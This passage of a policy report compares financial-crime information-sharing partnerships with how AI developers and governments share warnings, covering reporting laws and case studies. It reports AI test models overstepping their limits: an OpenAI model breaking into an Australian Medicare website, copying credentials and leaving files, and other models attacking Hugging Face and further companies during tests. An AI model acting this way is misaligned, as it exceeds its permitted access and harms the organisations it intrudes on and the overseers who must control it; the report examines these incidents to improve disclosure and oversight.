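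JMLIT+ has also sent selected operational requests to Australia's partnership, the Fintel Alliance, and helped with requests from the US. It is now testing operational exchanges with Gibraltar, Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man. The National Crime Agency may legally pass members' information to anyone if this serves one of its functions and a permitted purpose, but in practice it always seeks the consent of the member that supplied the information, much as FIUs do among themselves.

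Singapore's system is smaller and more tightly supervised. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed a digital platform called COSMIC with six major commercial banks. The banks use it to share details of customers whose accounts raise concerns about financial crime. A statute protects the banks when they share this information, and the regulator can see everything they share, so it can check for misuse.

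The platform currently covers only the misuse of companies, money laundering through trade, and the financing of weapons proliferation. The hypothetical investment scam would qualify only if it involved one of these, for instance if the ring used a shell company. The narrow scope limits how many innocent customers can end up on the platform, but it also leaves out most ordinary fraud. FATF reports that Singapore is concerned about risky customers moving to banks outside the scheme.

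### The EU's check in advance

Legal scholars Brewczyńska and Kosta have disputed the legal basis for partnerships in the EU. In a 2024 analysis summarised by U4, they concluded that voluntary exchanges of personal data lack a lawful basis under the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law, and breach its requirements of necessity and proportionality. They also found that partnerships often fail to define who is responsible for the data.

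Whether banks may share suspicions can depend on who runs the partnership. In the Dutch Fintell Alliance, employees of four major banks share a workplace with staff of the financial intelligence unit (FIU). Kosta and colleagues found the alliance's exchanges lawful, even though it has no statute of its own, because the FIU runs it and already has legal powers to obtain information from banks. A group of banks acting alone could not use that argument.

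Article 75 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1624, part of the EU's new anti-money-laundering rules, is meant to provide a common basis for sharing information. From 10 July 2027, banks and other firms with anti-money-laundering duties will be able to share information through partnerships, which authorities can join where appropriate. Before a partnership starts, supervisors must verify that it has suitable compliance mechanisms and consult the data protection authorities. The partnership must also complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it will use, before it starts.

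Under section 314(b), by contrast, a bank files a notice and can start sharing. The EU's approach will take longer to set up, but it should leave banks less uncertain about whether privacy regulators will object. Canada has a similar system. Since March 2025, Canadian firms have been able to share information under a code of practice, but only after the federal privacy commissioner approves it, which can take up to 135 days. In both cases the check applies to the arrangement as a whole, so a bank with an urgent warning doesn't have to wait for a new approval.

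Three German banks already exchange requests for information through safeAML, a project that went live in April 2025 and uses a trustee owned by the state of Hesse. Hesse's data protection authority helped settle the procedure. The project is open to banks elsewhere in Europe, and its organisers consider it a possible Article 75 partnership, according to FATF.

### Partnerships that cross borders

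The Europol Financial Intelligence Public Private Partnership (EFIPPP) began in 2017 with 28 institutions from 8 countries. FATF now counts 98 member institutions from more than 31 countries, some outside the EU. FATF's breakdown of 28 FIUs, 17 law enforcement agencies and 30 financial institutions adds up to only 75. The other 23 may be observers, such as banking associations, since EFIPPP reports around 100 "member institutions and observers".

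EFIPPP was set up to share both strategic and operational information, but its known output is mostly strategic. Its working groups have described criminal methods, with detailed risk indicators and no personal data, and mapped the legal routes for sharing between countries. It also encourages operational exchange among countries whose laws permit it, but U4 could not find out how often this happens.

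FRONTIER+ is more operational. Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre started it in October 2024, and by the end of 2025 it connected anti-scam agencies in 13 jurisdictions. Some of these agencies are themselves partnerships with banks, telecoms companies or online marketplaces. A bank can work with its national agency, which contacts the agency in the other country, so the bank need not send its customers' data directly to a bank abroad. This avoids some of the legal problems the New York bank would face.

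In two joint operations by FRONTIER+ members in 2025, police arrested 2,100 people, and authorities froze over 36,000 bank accounts and seized about S$28.2 million from them. The average of less than S$800 per account suggests that many of the accounts were nearly empty or held little that the authorities could seize. FATF, which published these figures, doesn't report how many arrests led to convictions or how many accounts belonged to innocent people. For comparison, Singapore's centre alone recovered more than S$140 million in 2025, out of over S$900 million in reported scam losses.

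These two partnerships are among at least 84 that FATF found worldwide, most of them domestic. FATF surveyed governments in September 2025 and received 78 responses, covering 55 jurisdictions and the European Commission. More than 200 jurisdictions belong to FATF or its regional counterparts, so most are missing from the sample, although FATF considers it sufficiently representative. The published list of respondents does not include the US, Canada, France or Germany, although FATF's report describes their schemes.

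When asked about obstacles, around 41% of the countries said legal gateways affect how much detail they can share, and about 28% mentioned technical limits, such as incompatible systems or security requirements. The law is sometimes less restrictive than people assume. Some respondents had a gateway but didn't use it in time because they misunderstood it or lacked clear guidance. Few partnerships use privacy-enhancing technology.

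FATF found that strategic exchange across borders is well established, while operational cooperation remains uneven. An operational exchange has to satisfy the privacy laws of both countries, which may differ on how long a recipient can keep the data. A German authority that must ensure deletion after a certain period, for instance, might not be able to send a name to a country whose police have to keep it longer. Police may also worry that a foreign court will reject evidence obtained this way. FATF reports that countries that had agreed on contact points and deadlines in advance did better, though it gives no response times.

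Both international bodies want such partnerships to expand. In July 2026, the Egmont Group (2026) committed to supporting partnerships that are "transnational in scope, where needed". FATF, under its current UK presidency, plans further work on sharing across borders and between companies.

### Do the partnerships work?

UK authorities credit JMLIT+ with more than 391 arrests between 2015 and the end of 2024. They also report that it identified over 10,700 accounts previously unknown to law enforcement and helped identify and freeze more than £248 million. Other partnerships publish similar totals. Hong Kong's, for example, reported 6,400 new suspicious accounts in 2023.

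These numbers are weak evidence that the partnerships work. U4 found no comprehensive independent evaluation of any such partnership. Most assessments come from the partnerships themselves, and few explain how they decided that an arrest or a frozen account resulted from shared information. Police might have found some of the same accounts with a court order. The UK total also includes over 8,100 closed accounts, but a closure is not necessarily a success, because banks sometimes drop customers merely to avoid risk (known as de-risking).

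FATF's survey cannot fill this gap because it relied largely on authorities' descriptions of their own arrangements. FATF acknowledges that there is little data on whether partnerships improve suspicious transaction reports. The consultancy KPMG evaluated the Dutch Fintell Alliance and found shorter lines of communication and effective collaboration, but these findings do not show how much crime the alliance prevented.

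The best figures on sharing between banks come from the UK, under its 2023 law. In a sample of six financial institutions, 65% of the investigations that began with shared information led the receiving bank to take what FATF calls "positive risk management action". This figure at least measures whether shared information led to a decision, but the sample is small, and a bank can act on a suspicion that later turns out to be wrong.

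Some critics doubt that more sharing is the right remedy. In interviews published in 2017, heads of FIUs estimated that 80% to 90% of suspicious transaction reports were of no immediate value to active investigations. Supporters of partnerships see this as a reason to tell banks more about what the police are looking for, so that banks send better reports. The legal scholar Benjamin Vogel, cited by U4, suggests that the problem may often be that public authorities lack the resources to assess the reports they already receive. If that is right, hiring more analysts at FIUs might achieve as much as a new partnership without spreading customers' data further. No independent evaluation has yet compared the two approaches.

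## What do AI developers and governments already share?

A bank that suspects fraud must report it to a financial intelligence unit, which can inform its counterparts abroad. AI developers have no comparable system. They exchange technical findings with one another, publish reports on misuse, and must notify some governments of the most serious incidents. Governments have only begun to discuss warning one another. The US developer in the invented case could describe the fraud ring's methods through some of these channels, but it would have to find its own way to get the ring's email address to the Chinese developer or the German police.

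### Between developers

The main organised channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are the only other members, as the forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026). In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the forum had spent the previous year working with the companies' experts and lawyers to define what they could share and set up legal protections. Such protections matter because competitors that exchange information can easily break antitrust law.

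The agreement covers three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes with examples:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns),
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and
- capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously.

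The second category covers threats to the models, not threats to the public from people who use them. The forum also limits the agreement to key risks to national security and public safety, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The hypothetical fraud ring pays for its accounts and asks for translations. It hasn't attacked the model or extracted any dangerous capability, so the US developer could not report it under the agreement.

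Most everyday misuse falls outside the agreement for the same reason, including investment and romance scams, fake job offers, routine phishing, harassment and political propaganda. Child sexual abuse material is also outside it, although companies can share signals about that through the Lantern programme. If a scammer uses a new jailbreak, the developer could share the jailbreak with the other members, but the agreement gives it no obvious basis for sharing the victims' names.

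The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, reports that members have shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The forum has also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update credits the exchange with helping companies make their models safer, but it gives no figures. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members sent, how quickly they sent them, or whether a warning from one company ever stopped an attack on another. The Egmont Group's statistics also have gaps, but they include a count of its members' requests.

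All six members are American. The forum plans to build further channels to governments where needed and to try out voluntary sharing with nonmember companies, starting with other developers of advanced models. This sharing could eventually include a French or Canadian developer. Including a Chinese one looks much harder, because the members already share information about suspected abuse by Chinese companies.

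Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were using the forum to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation means training one model on the answers of a more powerful one. It has many legitimate uses, but these companies' terms of service forbid competitors from extracting answers for this purpose. In June, Meserole argued that copying transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, so criminals can misuse the copy freely if its maker releases it.

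The case suggests that rivals can cooperate against abusive customers when they all stand to lose money. A developer protects its own business when it keeps a competitor from copying its model, but warning another developer about a fraud ring mainly benefits the ring's potential victims, such as pensioners in Germany. Banks have the same problem with voluntary sharing, since the benefit goes mainly to others.

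Even for distillation, the companies are unsure what they may legally share. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what security information developers can exchange under antitrust and export control law, especially on distillation. Export controls could become a bigger obstacle if the forum admits foreign companies, because a detailed account of how a model finds software flaws might count as controlled technology.

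### From developers to the public

Developers also publish reports on how criminals and governments misuse their systems. Several cases in this reference come from OpenAI's reports. Meserole notes that an August 2025 report from Anthropic described relatively unskilled criminals making and selling ransomware with AI. A November 2025 report from Google covered the first known malware that used a general-purpose model to write malicious functions on demand during an attack. Anthropic and Google have both reported misuse by groups linked to foreign states. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published coordinated accounts of five such groups that had used OpenAI's models.

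A public report needs no legal gateway if it leaves out personal data. The Chinese developer, a German bank and the police in Munich can all read it at the same time without joining anything first. Most of these reports contain strategic information, with some technical indicators. They are of little use for finding a particular account, because the developer publishing the report normally withholds the customer's name and email address.

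Suspects can read published reports too. A bank that published its suspicions could commit the offence of tipping off. A developer that has already banned the accounts is less likely to alert suspects by publishing, since the users will have noticed the ban. But if a fraud ring has accounts with other developers, a published description of its methods may prompt it to abandon those accounts before the other developers have saved the evidence.

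The reports are also selective, because each developer decides which cases to investigate, which of those to publish, and when. A rise in the number of scams a developer reports may mean that there are more scams or that the developer has hired more investigators.

Some reports also mention private referrals, such as the lead WhatsApp gave OpenAI in the 2026 Cambodian scam case, so companies do share operational information outside the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. The forum has also sometimes made sure that researchers at other member companies heard about findings in OpenAI's threat reports and jailbreaks Anthropic had published.

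Such referrals depend on people knowing whom to call. Developers have no equivalent of the Egmont principles for ordinary misuse, so when a competitor shares an email address, the company receiving it must decide for itself how far to trust the information and how it may use it.

### From developers to governments

Developers share some information with governments voluntarily. According to Meserole, many developers have their own channels to the US government, including to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. Meserole also asked for clarity about when information that a company volunteers could become public. A developer that fears disclosure may leave out the most useful details.

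The US has also considered a central body. In many industries, companies pool warnings about cyberattacks through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), and state and local governments have one too. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC under the Department of Homeland Security to spread warnings about AI security across critical infrastructure. When Meserole described the existing channels to Congress in June 2026, an AI-ISAC was not among them, which suggests that it was not yet operating. Meserole instead urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels, arguing that this would be faster than setting up new institutions. Meserole has an interest in this approach because the forum runs one of those channels, but the argument about speed is reasonable.

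Other reporting is compulsory, but only for incidents. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report "breakouts", in which an AI system escapes its test environment and attacks someone else's computers. Three states have passed their own reporting laws, and the EU has its own reporting duty for the most powerful general-purpose models.

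| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Who may receive it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one that has caused death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in a 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies |
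| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; in a 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | "Other governmental entities", at the office's discretion |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general; in a 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Unclear; some information is exempt from public disclosure |
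| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality arrangement with it |

Only California's law and the EU's apply so far. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's law formally takes effect the same day, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), its main duties, including incident reporting, begin on 1 January 2028.

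The state laws set a very high threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The listed crimes include theft "by false pretense", which fairly describes an investment scam. To qualify, though, the invented ring would need more than 20,000 victims who each lost as much as the Munich pensioner, and the model would have to be running the scam by itself.

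Near misses are also excluded, except in some cases where a model deceives its developer. While considering the bill, California legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm, according to an analysis for the State Assembly. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition, even though AI agents have broken into an Australian government website and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

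The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. Its Code of Practice includes major cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of model weights, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) also lists violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. An investment scam that empties many people's savings might therefore count, if a regulator accepted that lost savings are damaged property and that the model had contributed enough to the loss. Neither description suggests that the EU wants developers to report every account they ban for fraud.

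The Code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume that a company that follows it is complying with the AI Act. Signatories accept duties that last through a model's whole life. Under the commitment on incidents, they must track, document and report relevant information and correct the problem, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that hasn't signed still has to report under Article 55, but could argue about which incidents count. Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's own definition covers a hack that causes no injury, serious damage or disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

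### When the clock starts

New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company can't put off the deadline by continuing to investigate. Illinois uses a similar test, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue about when a suspicion became a discovery.

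A short deadline gives other people more time to protect themselves, but it makes the first report more likely to be wrong. Slides from the NIST workshop in May 2026 warn against timelines too short for thorough analysis. California and New York reduce the problem by letting developers amend their reports later, and the EU expects follow-up reports until the incident is resolved. In the Australian case, which involved no such deadline, OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

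The first report can be brief. California and New York both require the official reporting mechanism to collect the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it arose from the developer's internal use of a model. Unlike an FIU's request, the report need not include any link with another country, so an official who reads it may not realise that anyone abroad needs to know.

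Both states also accept reports from members of the public. In California, Cal OES's California Cybersecurity Integration Center invites them through a confidential online portal. California's law does not limit reporting to Californians, so a German victim or researcher could presumably use the portal. The state "may" review these reports, but it is only required to review those from developers.

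### Can the recipient tell a foreign government?

California's reporting section, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, lists the bodies to which state officials may pass a report. The list includes the US federal government but no foreign governments. A warning could still reach the German government, for example, if California decided to share it with the federal government and the federal government then decided to pass it on. Before sharing a report, the state must strongly consider any risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

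New York's wording is broader. Its office may send reports to "other governmental entities", a term the act does not define or limit to entities in the US. The office can consider how severe the incident is, whether risks are continuing, and whether it needs to coordinate with other agencies "or other entities". A foreign regulator could fit this wording, but a cautious official might assume that the legislature meant American bodies, since the act never mentions foreign ones. The office belongs to a department that supervises banks and so knows about cross-border cooperation.

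New York also exempts the reports from its freedom of information law, even after the office sends them to another body, but it cannot enforce that exemption in Germany. The act has no prior-consent rule like the one FIUs use, so New York would have to negotiate one or rely on trust.

The EU has the clearest permission to share. Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if the two sides have an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. As with the memoranda of understanding between financial intelligence units (FIUs), officials who have no arrangement when an incident happens must negotiate one during the emergency. The permission also concerns regulators, so it may not help if a foreign police force or hospital needs the warning.

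A report can cross borders more easily within the EU because developers notify the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities. It is less clear whether the Illinois agencies may send a report abroad.

None of these provisions obliges anyone to warn another country, with one possible indirect exception. When death or serious injury is imminent, California and New York require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This can be any law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction", so if the people in danger are in Munich, the Munich police arguably qualify. The laws neither state nor exclude this reading, and a developer's lawyers may prefer to call an American agency and leave any further warnings to it.

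A developer whose model causes a serious incident in several places may have to file several reports. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent US federal rule in place of their own, but not with a foreign one, so a report to the EU's AI Office doesn't replace one to California. The governments could then hold different accounts of the same incident, written at different times for different legal tests, with no routine way to compare them.

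### Between governments

There has been some work on a common vocabulary for incidents. The European Commission (2025) aims to align its draft guidance on a related duty, to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, with the OECD's reporting framework wherever possible. Authorities that classify incidents the same way can compare totals and recognise when they are dealing with the same kind of failure, but they still need permission and a secure channel to discuss a particular case.

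Government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, formed an international network in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members work mainly on how to test models and compare the results. This work could help a government judge whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but it would not reveal that someone in Cambodia is using the model to defraud pensioners. The network is also not an emergency warning service.

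The most direct attempt at such a service is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which French President Emmanuel Macron's government arranged in Paris on 9 November 2026. In its third commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers promise "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". They consider rapid alert systems essential and want to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity.

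The details are much more tentative. The signatories "recognize the value" of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about serious ones between companies, between governments, and between the two. On a new system, they see value only in exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what it might cover. The declaration doesn't set a deadline for warnings, name a contact point in any country, or include rules on what a recipient may do with the information.

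The declaration covers serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI, and other important early signs of serious harm. A fraud ring that uses a chatbot to write its messages probably falls below that level, as it does under the forum's agreement and the state laws. The declaration is more definite about employees, committing governments to offer them confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. These channels might reveal some incidents that a developer would rather keep quiet.

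The number of signatories depends on the date, because the declaration remains open. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, lists ten companies and six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway). The Dutch government's list, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but has only nine companies because it omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

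Google and Meta did not sign, and the French group CeSIA criticised the declaration as lacking teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The US did not sign either, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. China and Germany are also missing from both lists. A warning system limited to the listed countries would therefore leave out all three governments in the invented case.

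## What happened when AI developers had to warn another country?

In June 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Nobody in Australia noticed until OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the site almost three months later. The prime minister's office heard nine days after that. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events day by day from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister later gave parliament.

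OpenAI never meant to release the model, which ran without the full safeguards of the company's public products. It was answering research questions that it should have been able to settle from published statistics. According to Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, one question was how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare site of another agency, Services Australia. There it found a weakness that let it past the public pages. It ran commands, copied internal files and login credentials, and left some files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

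### 55 days until OpenAI noticed

The break-in took place on 18 June US time, which was early morning on 19 June in Australia. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 55 days later.

The team found it only because of another incident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, and began checking earlier training and test runs for similar behaviour. The review covers billions of runs and goes back to November 2025. By October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day on it and using around 7,000 dedicated processors, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

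At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Services Australia might never have found the break-in by itself. In the invented fraud case, someone would eventually complain to the police about the pensioner's missing savings. The break-in left the files in place and the site presumably still working, so nobody had a reason to complain.

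### 29 days until OpenAI told anyone in Australia

OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after it documented the break-in. Kwon told the hearing that the company "wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected.

OpenAI sent the five-paragraph email to an address where the public can report security flaws. It described a "security vulnerability", named the affected page and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, adds that the email was signed "Best".

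OpenAI took an extra month to get the facts right before sending its warning, but still got an important one wrong. It wrote in the 10 September email that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials, then listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved in its public apology on 28 September. The error matters because an agency that knows an outsider has its passwords can change them the same day.

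*OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI also told Victoria's health department on 10 September, but didn't tell a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales until 18 September or the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare until 24 September. OpenAI explained that the institute's case had not met its disclosure thresholds, since the model's attempts to get past the access controls had failed and the material it downloaded appeared to be public. Those thresholds may be sensible, but OpenAI set them alone, and an agency might well want to know about a failed break-in.

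Earlier in September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister. Marles later said Altman hadn't mentioned the break-in. It isn't clear whether Altman knew about it at the time.

### Nine days inside the government

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday. Services Australia's security staff checked the inbox once a day, and they began dealing with the message at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, almost 36 hours later. On Monday they started checking whether the weakness was real, and an executive gave colleagues an early warning. They confirmed the weakness on Tuesday 15 September, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, the same day.

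Until then, the staff had handled a report of a security flaw more or less as one would expect. But the news didn't reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for further details on 22 September, 12 days after OpenAI had offered them.

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later concluded in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that the government's procedures work well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise an incident like this one. Officials were unsure how new the incident was, so they didn't consider its wider importance early on. A technician would have seen the weakness as a fault to repair, and considering the policy implications was not part of a technician's job.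 The incident was a matter for the prime minister because a foreign company's AI model had exploited the weakness without anyone telling it to.

### The apology and the response

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the break-in public while in New York for the UN General Assembly. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese had complained to Altman about the delay and the use of a public inbox. The government set up a taskforce, ordered a review and began considering whether anyone had committed a crime.

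OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), where it called the break-in "a new kind of cyber incident". It conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Tilo (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* that OpenAI will promptly and directly notify any other agency it finds was affected, and will send updates as more facts emerge. OpenAI also restricted its research models' access to the network and expanded its monitoring of them. It promised Australian governments and businesses credits for its cyber-defence tools. It also promised a taskforce of independent local experts, which is due to propose better rules for reporting such cases before the end of 2026.

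Kwon repeated the apology at the Sydney hearing and said that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information". At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that his company had looked for unauthorised access to Australian government systems and found none. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) quotes Orr as saying that Anthropic would have told the government "within a matter of days or sooner". Australia has had no occasion to test this. OpenAI does not seem to be the only company that was slow to disclose. According to Fischer and Presta, Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during a test by an outside lab, and Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment.

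OpenAI and Anthropic told the hearing they would welcome a legal duty to report. PM&C's review, which judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting with fixed time limits. This would cover cyberattacks by AI agents and other "misaligned behaviour", meaning actions that a model's developer or user did not intend. The review also suggests that officials spend time working inside AI companies, and that Australia's technical agencies share information with the National Cyber Security Coordinator more quickly. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

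### Which delays could Australia have avoided?

Three remedies come up repeatedly in this case: a contact point that developers know about in advance, a reporting deadline, and a duty to send preliminary findings. Each would have helped with a different part of the delay.

| Delay | Known contact point | Deadline | Duty to send preliminary findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 days until OpenAI noticed | No help | No help if the clock starts on discovery | No help |
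| 29 days until OpenAI sent the email | Little help | Could have saved weeks, if the incident qualified | Could have saved most of it |
| About 36 hours until someone read the email | Could have saved nearly all of it | No help | No help |
| The rest of the nine days until the prime minister's office knew | Could have saved much of it, if the contact had been a national office | Would help only if it also bound the agency | Little help |

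Reporting rules can do least about the longest delay, the 55 days before discovery, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. A deadline that starts on discovery might give a developer a reason not to look hard. Only better monitoring of the website, or of the model while it ran, would have shortened the delay. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their sites, which is sound advice even though the model that broke in belonged to Kwon's own company.

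A duty to send preliminary findings would have done the most to shorten the 29-day delay, since it addresses OpenAI's stated reason for waiting. A deadline such as New York's 72 hours would have had a similar effect only if the law had covered the incident, and the definitions in the US state laws probably don't cover it. A deadline alone also seems less useful because a company can keep arguing about whether an incident qualifies until it has finished investigating.

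A contact point seems the easiest of the three to arrange, and it would have avoided the embarrassment of the public inbox. If OpenAI had written to the National Cyber Security Coordinator as well as to Services Australia, the Coordinator could have worked out who else needed to know while Services Australia repaired the website. But the contact has to understand why the message matters, or an email to a better address could still have sat with people who saw only a software fault.

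Speed also creates problems for the recipient. The published messages show that government staff worried about OpenAI announcing the break-in before Canberra was ready. An early private warning gives a government time to prepare, but a company that must also inform its other victims, its investors or the press can't keep the news quiet for long. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had misbehaved. With that many recipients, a standard form and a contact list would help, so that staff don't have to search for an address each time.

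Neither data localization nor any other restriction on sending data abroad caused these delays, so a treaty removing every legal barrier to sharing would not have changed the Australian timeline. OpenAI never cited such a law to explain the wait. The email needed only the date, the affected page and what the model had done there, none of which would identify a customer or a patient. OpenAI was reporting only on itself, so it had no user's privacy to protect.

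### The Hugging Face incident and the EU

The Hugging Face break-in, which led OpenAI to search its records, also tested Europe's reporting rules. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most powerful general-purpose models. The company also published a technical report and let an outside organisation investigate. Formally, this went better than in Australia, because Europe had a law and a designated recipient, and OpenAI filed a report.

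Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office nevertheless found OpenAI's report insufficient. In October the European Commission, to which the AI Office belongs, sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. Stanciuc (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, writes that the Commission asked, among other things, whether the incidents had affected any organisations based in the EU. This is basic information for a cross-border warning system, yet the regulator still had to ask for it months after the break-ins.

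It is disputed whether OpenAI had to report at all. One doubt is whether a hack that injures nobody counts as a serious incident under the AI Act. The Act also exempts research, and both companies' models were undergoing tests when they broke out. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned in October whether the Act covers such tests. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

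The second doubt matters more for future warnings. The model that entered the Medicare site was also internal and ran without the full safeguards of a public product. If the exemption covers such models even after they have broken into someone else's computers, the reporting duty may not apply when a model is least restrained. The opposite view has a drawback too, since a developer that has to treat every odd test result as a possible legal matter may test less or write less down.

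Accounts differ on how far the EU has gone. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry in October as an investigation, and so do Fischer and Presta. A Commission spokesperson has since told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December 2026, then, no formal proceedings had opened, though they could open that month or in January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but its enforcement powers began only on 2 August, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI's report turns out to have been voluntary, an investigation that grew partly out of it would probably not encourage other developers to report.

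### Tumbler Ridge

In Australia and the EU, OpenAI reported something its own models had done. In Canada, it had a misuse signal about a user and decided not to pass it on.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the suspect's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its abuse-detection systems flagged conversations about gun violence. Staff considered informing the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. By OpenAI's account, they decided against it because they judged that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was the company's threshold for referring users to the police. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

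Later in February, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it had made its referral threshold more flexible, so a user might now qualify without having discussed a target, a method and a time. The company said it would have referred the account under the new rules, and it promised Canadian police a direct point of contact. It also disclosed that the suspect had opened a second account after the ban, so closing the first account, most developers' usual response to misuse, had not kept this user off ChatGPT.

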